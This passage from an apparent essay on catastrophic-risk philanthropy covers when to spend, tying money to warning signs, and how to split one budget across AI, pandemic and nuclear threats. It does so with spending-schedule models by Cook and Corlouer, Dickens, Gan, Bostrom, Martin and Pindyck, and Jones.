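| 90% | 0.475 | 22% | 38% |
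| 80% | 0.44 | 16% | 28% |
| 70% | 0.405 | 9% | 15% |
| 60% | 0.37 | None | None |

An 80% accurate signal would lead her to respond to a false alarm in 14% of cases and miss a rising threat in 6%, but it would still improve her decision. A 60% accurate signal would be worthless to her because no result would give her a reason to abandon the programme. Even a reassuring result would lower the chance that the threat is rising only from 30% to 22%, the point at which the two uses are equally good. Before waiting for information, a funder should work out which result would change her plan and how likely she is to get it in time.

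### What ten years could reveal about each threat

Ten more years of the war record would be almost useless for this decision. Suppose, for simplicity, that the yearly hazard of a very large war is a constant 1% if the threat is rising and a constant 0.5% if it isn't. Ten years without such a war would lower the probability of the higher hazard from 30% to 29%. Lowering it to 22% would take about eighty years without one. Clauset's statistical test would need at least a century. A great-power war would be much stronger evidence, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent the war.

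A funder could learn more from arms-control talks, warhead numbers and crises over Taiwan. These are worth following, especially if an agreement or a crisis creates an opportunity to do something useful. But even with ten more years of better data, experts might still disagree about what these developments mean for the chance of war.

Biological tools are easier to test. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was too small to rule out a moderate effect. A new trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. Researchers could run such a trial within a few years and repeat it as AI improves. The results would still reveal little about secret state programmes or how many people want to start an epidemic.

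AI capabilities are the easiest to learn about. In a year, a task horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every 5.5 months grows about 4.5-fold. Good measurements could probably distinguish these rates, though companies may keep their most capable systems internal. The measurements would not show how likely advanced AI is to end in catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about that risk. It found that evaluations of dangerous capabilities were among the most informative questions that could be answered by 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lists four early indicators of whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, chosen in a study with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled forecasters. Metaculus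 asks people to combine a forecast of each indicator with a forecast of the final outcome. If an indicator would barely change someone's estimate of the outcome, that person has little reason to wait for it.

AI is also the threat for which a ten-year wait could do the most harm. If the expert panel's probability of AGI before 2040 is spread evenly over the years until then, there is about a 15% chance that AGI arrives in the next ten years. The AI Futures Project's forecasts imply a much higher chance. Spending several months on careful measurement might be worth the delay, but if a funder waited ten years for a clearer answer, AGI could arrive while they were still waiting.

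### Choices between acting and waiting

She can also start with spending that is easy to stop. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* finds that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it preserves flexibility. A two-year grant or a regulation with an expiry date works similarly. But experienced staff may not leave secure jobs for a temporary programme, and a manufacturer won't build a vaccine factory for a one-year contract. Temporary spending is most useful when the programme can achieve something before it ends and results will be available when it comes up for renewal.

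Paying for monitoring can bring the information sooner. Suppose monitoring would give the funder in the earlier example an 80% accurate signal, but waiting for it would make all her spending 5% less effective. If the good she does is proportional to what she spends, monitoring is worth up to about 11% of her budget. Its total value may be much higher because other funders could use the results too, but each may leave the others to pay for it.

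The same reasoning applies to forecasts. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that better forecasting could save very many lives in expectation, even if it improves knowledge only modestly and only one to five years ahead. This is plausible if governments and funders would act differently on the new estimates, but much less plausible if they lack the money or authority to respond or would choose the same programme anyway.

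Another possibility is to build something now and decide later how to use it. For example, a factory that can switch between vaccines can be built before scientists know which virus is coming. A government team that can test AI systems for several kinds of danger can change its priorities as evidence arrives. In the worked example, general capacity that is ready today and can be redirected with perfect information is better than the specialised programme unless it is at least 27% less effective at each use. With an 80% accurate signal, the limit is 16%.

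General capacity can still be a poor investment if people don't use it. Scientists leave, equipment becomes obsolete, and staff forget procedures they haven't practised. Regular exercises and useful everyday work would help maintain capacity. A laboratory that tests hospital samples in quiet years is more likely to be ready for an epidemic than one that only prepares for emergencies.

### Tying money to warning signs

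A funder can commit to spend more if a named warning sign appears, which lets her keep money in reserve without settling every argument during a crisis. In the worked example, she should choose the programme once the chance that the threat is rising exceeds 22%. If she waited until she was 95% confident, she would ignore a lot of evidence that should already have changed her decision.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds, issued in 2017, show how such a trigger can come too late. If an outbreak met certain conditions, investors would lose money and the World Bank could send it to poor countries. For Ebola, one condition was at least 20 deaths in a second country. The outbreak of 2018 to 2020 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,000 people but didn't meet this condition, so the bonds paid nothing. For Covid-19, at least twelve weeks had to pass after the outbreak began. The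 bonds released about $196 million in April 2020, when the virus had already spread around the world.

Strict conditions protected investors from paying for outbreaks that stayed small, but they made the money much less useful for stopping an outbreak early. A philanthropic fund has no investors to protect, so it can accept more false alarms. It could release a small amount for testing and contact tracing after the first cluster of cases, and a larger amount if the disease began to spread between countries.

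AI companies use capability thresholds to trigger stronger safeguards, but it can be hard to tell when a model has crossed one. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make weapons capable of mass casualties, though it had not confirmed this. Acting without proof was sensible, because waiting for it would have left the model less protected if it was already dangerous.

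People may also agree that a warning sign has appeared but disagree about what it means. The biosecurity experts' earlier answers implied that risk would rise fivefold if AI matched a top team of virologists. After AI did so, a later panel's estimate of the risk was no higher than the original one. A funder who had promised to increase her biosecurity spending fivefold after such a result would have had to decide whether the new estimate justified breaking her promise.

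A company can also weaken its promise before the warning comes. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. There is a case for this exception, because one company's restraint may achieve little if users can easily get the same capability elsewhere. But it makes the commitment less reliable when companies are racing each other, which is when outsiders would most want to rely on it.

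Funders have similar reasons to abandon their own promises. Investments may have fallen, other grants may seem more urgent, or the people who made the commitment may have left. Putting the money in a separate account with independent trustees would make the promise harder to cancel. The trustees would need written instructions about who measures the warning sign, what to do if the measurements stop, and who can change the threshold.

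The right threshold also depends on how long the response takes. If a detection network takes three years to build, a funder can't wait for a signal that usually comes six months before the danger. She has to start building earlier and reserve the money released by the signal for things that can expand quickly, such as staff at existing laboratories or supplies from working factories. How much she can achieve after a late warning depends on what she has already built.

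## Spending schedules when the date of danger is unknown

A funder with money to reduce the danger from advanced AI has to decide each year how much to spend, without knowing how many years she has. Optimal control, a branch of mathematics, can find the best spending schedule for the whole period instead of a single best amount.

### A simple rule

Suppose that the danger comes only when AI arrives, that each year's spending protects people only in that year, and that returns are logarithmic, as before. Suppose also that leftover money is worthless once AI has arrived. The best share of the fund to spend in year t is then

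f(t) ÷ (1 − F(t))

where f(t) is the chance that AI arrives in year t and F(t) is the chance that it has arrived before then. If AI has a 5% chance of arriving this year, given that it hasn't arrived already, she should spend 5% of the fund. Investment returns don't affect this share. A higher return makes each saved dollar grow more, but it also means that she needs to save fewer dollars for later years, and with logarithmic returns the two effects cancel.

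The next table applies the rule to three forecasts from 2026. The forecasts are for somewhat different kinds of AI, and the calculation excludes futures in which AI never arrives, because spending would have no effect in them.

| Forecast | Best share of the fund to spend |
|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2.2% a year until 2040 |
| Ord | 4.4% a year for five years |
| AI Futures Project, November | 35–65% in 2027 |

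A funder who puts 10% weight on a 50% chance of arrival in 2027, and 90% on the panel's forecast, should spend about 7% of her fund in 2027. A small weight on early dates therefore makes the spending rate several times higher.

The rule doesn't account for the possibility that research done this year may still be useful in ten years, that influence over AI companies may fade or become more expensive, or that early work on a very hard problem may achieve almost nothing until much more work is done.

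### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model that includes all of these. They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and spends it on research or influence. Research covers safety knowledge and the people who produce it. Influence is the degree of control over how companies develop AI, which might come from personal connections or from policy. The fund, M, changes each year by

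M′ = r(t)M − x_R − x_I

where r(t) is its growth rate, and x_R and x_I are the amounts spent on research and influence. The spending adds to a stock of research, R, and a stock of influence, I:

R′ = x_R^(η_R) × R^(α_R) + λ_R R

I′ = x_I^(η_I) × I^(α_I) × c(t) + λ_I I

The exponents η produce diminishing returns within each year. Cook and Corlouer set η at 0.3 for research, so doubling a year's spending yields 23% more research, and at 0.2 for influence, where doubling yields 15% more. The exponents α describe whether the existing stock makes further progress easier. Cook and Corlouer set α at 0 for research, which means no effect, and at 0.3 for influence, because people with a good reputation find it easier to gain influence.

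Both stocks depreciate, so the λs are negative. Research loses 3% of its value a year, while influence loses half of its value every 2.8 years, for example because the companies the funder knows fall behind others. Competition for influence also raises its price. The factor c(t) starts at 1 in 2015, falls to 0.6 by 2022 and eventually reaches 0.02, when influence costs fifty times as much as in 2015.

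The two stocks together determine preparedness, S:

S = [γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the relative importance of research, and ρ describes how easily one stock can replace the other. At ρ = 1, the two stocks are perfect substitutes. When ρ is very low, the scarcer stock limits preparedness, so excellent research achieves little if no company will use it.

An S-shaped curve turns preparedness into Q, the chance that things go well if AGI arrives at that moment:

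Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. Finally, the funder chooses the spending path that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t, and d is a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes and anything else that would make the work useless. Cotton-Barratt compared an early deadline with a late one, whereas this integral averages over every possible date.

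The S-curve departs most from logarithmic returns, under which the first dollar always does the most good. On the S-curve, one more unit of preparedness adds l × Q × (1 − Q) to the chance of success, Q. It adds 2.8 times as much when Q is 50% as when it is 10%, and 250 times as much as when it is 0.1%. A funder whose chance of success is very low may therefore do better to save until she can afford to reach the steeper part of the curve.

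### From 5% to 35% a year

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three levels of difficulty and three median dates for AGI. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% for the easy problem, 10% for the medium one and 4% for the hard one. The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much better the best schedule does, measured by U, than spending 4% every year.

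| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

(The ranges are there because Cook and Corlouer give different figures in different places.)

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is probably near, but slower spending if AGI is probably decades away. Faster spending is most likely better in the first case because there is no time to let the money grow before trying to reach the steep part of the curve. The hard problem with a 2030 median needs the fastest spending of all, yet the right schedule gains only 12% there, compared with 39% for the medium problem.

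These rates are less drastic than they sound because Cook and Corlouer assumed that the fund would grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5% over about ten years. If growth slowed smoothly, it would average about 14% between 2022 and 2030. A funder who spent 12% a year would then finish with more money than she started with, while one who spent 35% a year would have about a fifth of the original amount left. With growth of 5% a year, the best rate is lower, though still above the growth rate, so the 12% rate doesn't apply to a funder whose investments earn 5%.

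Raising the discount rate from 2% to 5% speeds up spending, as does assuming that returns diminish less. U is 0.32 with the $4 billion in starting money that Cook and Corlouer assumed, 0.09 with a tenth of that sum, and 0.67 with ten times as much. The richer funder also spends a larger share of her money each year, because she can afford to move up the steep part of the curve at once, while the poorer one has to save up first.

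All these results rest on about forty inputs that Cook estimated, by Cook's own admission sometimes after only five minutes' thought. A later addition to the post replaces nearly all of these estimates with ranges and compares how well different plans do on average. The best fixed spending rate is 4–6% a year. If the rate can change once, in 2030, the best plan is to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. The addition used few random samples, but for someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is, it is a better guide than any single cell of the table.

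Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is how it treats other people's research. If academics and companies will do most of the work anyway, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that her spending can't delay AGI, which excludes one of the main possible benefits of influence.

### A warning before the end

The model can include a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly how long remains before AGI and can spend part of her fund on last-minute work. Being able to spend 10% of the fund over six months raised U by 36%, and 20% over a year raised it by 56%. Including the alarm also increased the optimal spending rate before it, probably in part because earlier work makes last-minute work more productive. With Cook and Corlouer's inputs, doubling the research already done yields 23% more research during the warning period.

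The size of these gains is doubtful because the equations raise money to a different power before and after the alarm, so the results depend on whether the funder counts in dollars or millions of dollars. Switching from millions to dollars would make last-minute research look about nine times less productive relative to what she had already built. A real warning would also be far less certain than the one in the model.

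Saving for a late arrival of AGI is the best plan only in unusual cases, even though a late arrival leaves more time for money to grow. In one example, the median arrival date is 2030, but the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately is only 0.1%. Success is almost hopeless if AGI arrives early, but after a few decades of growth there would be enough money for further spending to raise the chance of success steeply. The plan also requires a low discount rate, 0.5% in this example, and influence must either stay affordable or matter little. It matters little in this example because research can replace most of it.

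Conversely, even with a median danger date of 2050, fast spending is best if research can't replace influence and influence is quickly becoming more expensive, because the chance to buy it cheaply will not return.

### Why Dickens's model gives lower rates

Dickens built a simpler model of the same choice, described in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* AGI is safe if donors have paid for enough research by the time it arrives, but nobody knows how much is enough. Once a decade, the donors choose how much to spend. They maximise the sum, over all decades, of

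P(AGI arrives then) × P(research is sufficient) × ln(money left)

If the median date of danger is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is a century away, donors should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% afterwards. The best rate never exceeds 5%, compared with Cook and Corlouer's 25–35% for a 2030 median.

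The last term of the formula explains much of the gap. Donors in this model want money left over to spend on good things after AGI arrives, so spending on research has a cost even if the world is about to change completely. An earlier draft, which gave leftover money no value, called for spending a much larger share each decade and, under some conditions, the entire budget at once.

Because extinction counts as zero, an arbitrary choice of units also affects how strongly the logarithm discourages spending. Spending half of a $10 billion fund lowers the logarithm of what remains by 3% if the donors count in dollars, and by 30% if they count in billions of dollars.

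Waiting is also less of a disadvantage in Dickens's model because money turns into research instantly and at any scale. In Cook and Corlouer's model, spreading a sum evenly over ten years buys five times as much research as spending it all in one year, so a funder who waits for the dangerous decade wastes most of her money. Their fund also grows faster, so it can sustain a higher spending rate for the same number of years.

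Dickens has since dropped the assumption about leftover money. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), he plans his own giving assuming that his money won't matter after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world. Cook also guesses that capital will probably be useless after superintelligence and concludes that donating more aggressively makes sense. If they are right, the main argument for the 5% limit no longer holds. A donor who expects money to keep its value and has other good uses for it still has a reason to save some.

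### What has changed since 2022

The three median dates in Cook and Corlouer's table were 8, 18 and 28 years away when they published it. Counted from the end of 2026, those intervals give 2034, 2044 and 2054. Ord's median of 2038 falls between the first two, and the expert panel's is slightly later than the last. The AI Futures Project's dates are earlier than all three. Cook and Corlouer also used a distribution that gives very little probability to the next few years, so anyone who considers arrival in 2027 a serious possibility should spend faster than even the schedule for their earliest median.

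Their figures for money are just as dated. They estimated that people had set aside $4 billion for AI out of about $32 billion in effective altruist wealth. Of that wealth, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. Without his money, the same 15% share comes to $2.3 billion, and annual growth in the movement's wealth since 2015 falls from about 20% to about 6%. Both corrections would have lowered the best spending rate.

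The money has since grown again. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the couple's foundation at about $10 billion. Coefficient Giving's AI grants, at more than $1 billion in 2026, are about 5% of that total. The spending rate is about 10% if half of the money is meant for AI, and more than 30% if only 15% is. Cook and Corlouer's complaint that funders were spending at most 3% a year on AI risk no longer applies to the largest of them.

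Donors from the AI companies could bring in far more. They have an estimated $370 billion, but how much of it reaches AI safety depends on how easily they can sell their shares, how fast they give and which causes they choose, as Pierre Chuzeville (2026) points out in *AI safety philanthropic capital*. If a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would have about nine times the sum in the 2022 model. According to the calculation with ten times the money, a single funder controlling all of the field's money should spend at a much higher rate.

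A donor with her own small fund has a different reason to hurry, because her later dollars would compete with everyone else's. Coefficient Giving is speeding up its global health giving partly because it expects much more money from other donors in the coming years (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*, a Slovenian news report, says that saving one more child's life could soon cost $15,000 or more, up from about $5,000. If so, a donor's money would have to triple in the meantime to make waiting worthwhile.

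The new money might not come. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan reported in September 2026 that it depended on two companies listing their shares. Anthropic has since gone public, but Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter put the chance of this at 10% or more. Such a crash would probably also slow AI progress, which might make the missing money less urgent. But a donor who had spent everything in expectation of the new money could not help keep good organisations open.

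### When time is also a resource

In both models, spending has no effect on when AI arrives. Some work from 2026 examines what happens if governments or companies can delay it. The AI Futures Project has proposed a limit on the existential risk that each leading company may create per month, for example 1%. But a country that slows its own companies for too long could lose its lead to a rival.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether a regulator can promise both to keep the risk below a ceiling and to keep the delay below a limit. An AI company divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. The hazard is

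[h(A) + k(A) × A′] × e^(−K)

Here A is the capability of the best model and A′ is how fast it is rising. The term h(A) is a state risk from running the model, and k(A) × A′ is a transition risk from moving to a stronger one. Accumulated safety knowledge, K, reduces both risks.

K has to reach at least ln(h/c) to keep the final model's hazard below a ceiling c. In Gan's scenario, that model's state risk without any safety knowledge is 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work takes at least 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows a delay of up to 12 months, which sets a limit of 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the hazard ceiling and the time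 limit.

One plan that comes close is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop AI along the original path, a year late. Because computing power quadruples during that year, the company can match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves much more for safety. This plan meets both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

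The plan also shows the value of learning how productive safety research is. If the regulator knew it was as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of it would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1%. A philanthropist can't control how a company uses its computers, but she could fund studies of how much particular kinds of safety work reduce the risk. She would have to fund them early, because three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, and most foundations need longer than that to plan and make a grant.

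*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines where extra computing power for safety should come from. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged. Taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety work more time but delays better services. Taking it from customers causes a smaller loss if they will get most of the computing power freed once development is complete; otherwise, taking it from capability research does. Taking it from customers and doing most of the safety work early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. In both cases, this removes about half of the hazard summed over time.

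Early safety work is valuable here because the knowledge it produces protects against every danger that comes later. In many models of economic growth, people instead spend more on safety later, once they are richer. Gan's result depends partly on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with the share of computing power devoted to it rather than the amount. If ten times as many chips produced much more safety research, waiting for them would look better.

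None of the percentages in either paper was measured. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project. He works out how productive safety research is from the project's guess that a strict safety regime would lower the risk to about 40%. Calculating how much knowledge a ceiling requires is useful whatever the true numbers are.

### The best date for people now alive

Delay also has a cost that none of these models counts, because people die while they wait for the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the question from a "person-affecting" standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by curing ageing. Launching it at once then lengthens the average life as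 long as the chance that it kills everyone, x, satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The answer is less extreme if waiting makes AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. Average lifespan is longest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

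(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + g)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and g is the rate at which the risk falls. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, they should wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 19%. If it removes half each year, they should wait about four years and launch at 3%. If it removes only 1% a year, they should launch immediately, since the wait would kill more people than it saved. Bostrom finds the same pattern, with the longest delays when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow.

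These answers depend largely on what someone cares about. For somebody who cares only about whether humanity survives, the downside of waiting is the risk of other existential catastrophes, not ordinary deaths. If that other risk is 0.1% a year and safety research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, she should wait about 38 years, until the AI risk is just under 1%.

There are good reasons to reject Bostrom's standpoint as a guide to policy. People alive today don't care only about how long and how well they live. Many want their children to have full lives and humanity to continue, and a 96% chance of extinction would make both unlikely. Bostrom considers concern for relatives, but thinks the interests of the young and the old might roughly cancel out. An average also doesn't show how the benefits are distributed. If 3% of people lived for 1,400 years and everybody else died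 at once, the average would be 42 years, slightly more than today's 40. The calculation also leaves out futures worse than death. Bostrom presents it as one perspective among several and leaves the interests of future generations for other work.

His standpoint still matters to a funder who gives some weight to people alive now. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, many of them would die before a success in 2050. Adding this rate to Cook and Corlouer's 2% discount rate would give 4.5%, close to their highest value of 5%, which calls for faster spending.

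Bostrom's advice about when to pause depends less on whose interests count. He expects safety research to speed up greatly once people have a system ready to launch, because they can study it directly instead of guessing what it will look like. The fastest progress might last only weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still rapid gains. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests during the pause have option value, since people can launch soon if a system keeps passing them and wait longer if it fails. But he warns that a pause could backfire, for example by moving development to less careful countries or by coming so early that nobody agrees to another.

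Cook and Corlouer expect nearly the opposite about the final months. They assume that extra money will buy very little research once AGI is close, because only a few people inside the leading company will have the necessary access. With their inputs, doubling research spending in that period yields only 3.5% more research. Both views could be right if safety research speeds up enormously inside the company but an outside funder has no way to pay for more of it. The funder would then gain little by holding back a large reserve, and more by paying beforehand for researchers whom the company will let in.

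## One budget for several threats

The models of spending on AI risk assume the money is reserved for that risk. A funder who also worries about pandemics and nuclear war has to choose the threat and the year together, because a dollar spent on AI risk today can't be spent on vaccines in ten years.

### Three threats over two decades

Suppose a funder expects these chances of catastrophe:

| | First decade | Second decade |
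|---|---|---|
| AI | 6% | 2% |
| Pandemics | 1% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 1% |
| Sum | 8% | 6% |

The numbers are invented. Suppose also that protection lasts one decade, that unspent money earns nothing, and that spending in each of the six cells has the logarithmic returns of the fifty-year example. The best plan again divides the budget in proportion to the risks, which here sum to 14 points. First-decade AI work gets 6/14 of the money, or 43%, and the first decade as a whole gets 8/14, or 57%.

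That 57% combines three different schedules. In the first decade, she spends three quarters of her AI money, half of her nuclear money and a quarter of her pandemic money. If she instead spent 57% of each in that decade, it would be as bad as losing about 10% of her budget.

The answer changes if pandemic defences last, as ventilation and factories do. Money spent on them early then protects people in both decades, so without investment returns she should spend all the pandemic money, 4/14 of the budget, in the first decade. That raises the first decade's share to 11/14 of the budget, or 79%. At a return of 5% a year, she should spend only about 69% in the first decade, because part of the pandemic money does more good if it grows first. Below about 2.9% a year, she should still spend the full 79%.

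### Which mistakes cost most

In the next table, the funder follows the original 57% plan but is wrong about one threat. Protection again lasts one decade.

| She planned for | The truth is | Equivalent share of the budget lost |
|---|---|---|
| AI: 6%, then 2% | 2%, then 6% | 27% |
| AI: 6%, then 2% | 1.5%, then 0.5% | 19% |
| Pandemics: 1%, then 3% | 3%, then 1% | 15% |
| Nuclear war: 1%, then 1% | 0.5%, then 1.5% | 2% |

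Mistakes about the largest threat cause the largest losses, so she should put most of her forecasting effort there. Getting the timing of the AI risk backwards is even worse than ignoring the forecasts and dividing the money equally among the six cells, which would lose 23%. If she can't tell whether the AI danger will come early or late, she can split the AI money evenly between the decades and lose only 7% either way.

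She can repair part of a mistake if she notices it after ten years and reallocates the remaining money. If she planned for an early AI danger and it comes late, this cuts her loss from 27% to 19%. If she planned for a late danger and it came early, her loss falls only to 22%, because the money she saved can no longer help with the danger she missed.

Overestimating how long protection lasts is also worse than underestimating it. If she wrongly assumes that pandemic defences wear out, she loses about 9% of her budget. If she wrongly assumes that they last, she reaches the second decade with nothing set aside for pandemics and loses 18%, even if she then takes money from the other threats.

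Overestimating and underestimating a risk can waste similar shares of a budget but do very different amounts of harm. If the real AI risk is four times what the planner assumed in both decades, she wastes about 16% of her budget, slightly less than the 19% she wastes if it is a quarter of what she assumed. But the underestimate leaves nearly four times as much avoidable risk in place as the overestimate, because there was more risk to remove.

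### When one threat changes another

For a funder who cares only about whether humanity is still there after twenty years, spending on the second decade's defences helps only if humanity survives the first decade, which has a 92% chance with these figures. Spending on the first decade helps only if humanity then survives the second, which has a 94% chance. These two corrections almost cancel, so the first decade's share rises by less than a percentage point. A funder who also values the years in between has more reason to spend early.

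AI could raise the other risks. Suppose two of the three points of pandemic risk in the second decade come from people using AI to design viruses, and lasting safeguards built in the first decade would reduce both this danger and the danger from AI itself. Those two points then belong with early AI work, and the first decade's share rises to 10/14, or 71%. If the funder counts AI-designed viruses in both her AI estimate and her pandemic estimate, she will set aside too much money for them.

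AI could also remove the other risks. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI arrives safely in the first decade and ends the danger from pandemics and nuclear war. The expected risk in the second decade falls from 6% to 4%, so the first decade should get 8/12 of the money, or 67%. Spending earlier is better in both of these stories about AI, even though they are nearly opposite.

War has a smaller effect on timing but a larger one on the choice of threat. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a great-power war in the first decade. This war would stop short of nuclear catastrophe but end cooperation between governments, doubling the AI and pandemic risks in the second decade. Preventing war then protects against all three threats, and its share of the budget in the first decade rises from 7% to 10%. The share spent on all threats in that decade stays at about 57%. Founders Pledge, a charity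 that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes a 2025 grant for a dialogue between the United States, Russia and China. The dialogue covers both nuclear weapons and catastrophic risks, so part of the grant's value could lie outside nuclear policy.

### Why a society may not want to prevent every catastrophe

Preventing a catastrophe can cost so much that it makes the whole society poorer, and any further spending is then a greater sacrifice. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society may therefore be right to prevent only some catastrophes, even if each one is worth preventing on its own.

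In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a later date, and each will halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date. While both threaten, people would give up as much as 40% to prevent one of them, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. But once people have prevented one, preventing the other is worth only 33%, less than it costs, because they no longer face losing three quarters of their consumption. The best policy is to prevent exactly one, and it doesn't matter which.

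The general rule uses w, the largest share of consumption that people would give up for good to prevent a catastrophe, and τ, the share it actually costs. Both have to be converted into units of welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Here η, which must be above 1, describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value, like γ in the growth models. The best set of catastrophes to prevent is the one with the highest value of

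(1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)s)

When a society prevents several catastrophes, the benefits add up but the costs multiply. If it is already preventing one catastrophe with benefit B₁, a second with benefit B₂ and cost K₂ is worth preventing only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁.

Dealing with the most serious threat first and then considering the next can also give the wrong answer. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, preventing one catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it. Preventing either of two others costs a fifth and is worth three eighths. A society that could prevent only one should choose the first, but the best plan is to prevent the other two and accept the first.

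Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to seven catastrophes, using rough estimates of probability, damage and cost. With η at 2, a society should prevent a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With η at 4, it should also prevent a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. Climate is added because a higher η gives more weight to the worst losses, and a climate catastrophe would do great damage, though it is unlikely in any one year. Martin and Pindyck call these numbers speculative, and how the list changes with η is more instructive than either list.

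Their result applies less directly to human extinction. In their model, other dangers make preventing a given catastrophe more valuable, because people who are likely to be poorer value what they have left more. But if the other dangers could cause extinction, they make prevention less valuable, because people saved from one may die from another. A private donor also spends far too little to make society poorer. She still has to compare all her options, simply because her own money is limited.

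The rule also can't be used to decide when to act, because it treats the chance of each catastrophe as the same every year. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that the chance of a climate catastrophe is more likely to rise. A government using their method would have to repeat the calculation as the risks changed, and a threat it had sensibly accepted in one decade might be worth preventing in the next.

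Following the rule can also mean concentrating money on some threats, whereas the two-decade example spreads it across all of them. Under one of Martin and Pindyck's assumptions about cost, reducing a risk in stages costs as much as doing it all at once, and the best policy is to deal fully with some catastrophes, ignore others and partly reduce at most one. With logarithmic returns, the first dollar in any cell does a great deal of good, so every threat gets some money. A funder who spreads her money widely is therefore assuming that the returns to spending on each threat diminish quickly.

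### How much a society might spend on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American government agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the country's yearly output per person.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which everyone faces at the end of a period of some years. If s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the best s satisfies

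s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure. If the risk is 1% and a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8%, so people should spend nearly 2% of their income.

The full model gives much higher figures. Its main case has a 1% risk after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9%, if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation as large as today's. All the other results ignore future generations.

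A more distant danger justifies spending less each year but more in total. If the risk comes after five years, the best rate is 16.9% of GDP a year, which totals about 85% of one year's GDP. If it comes after twenty years, the best rate is 10.2% a year, which totals about twice one year's GDP.

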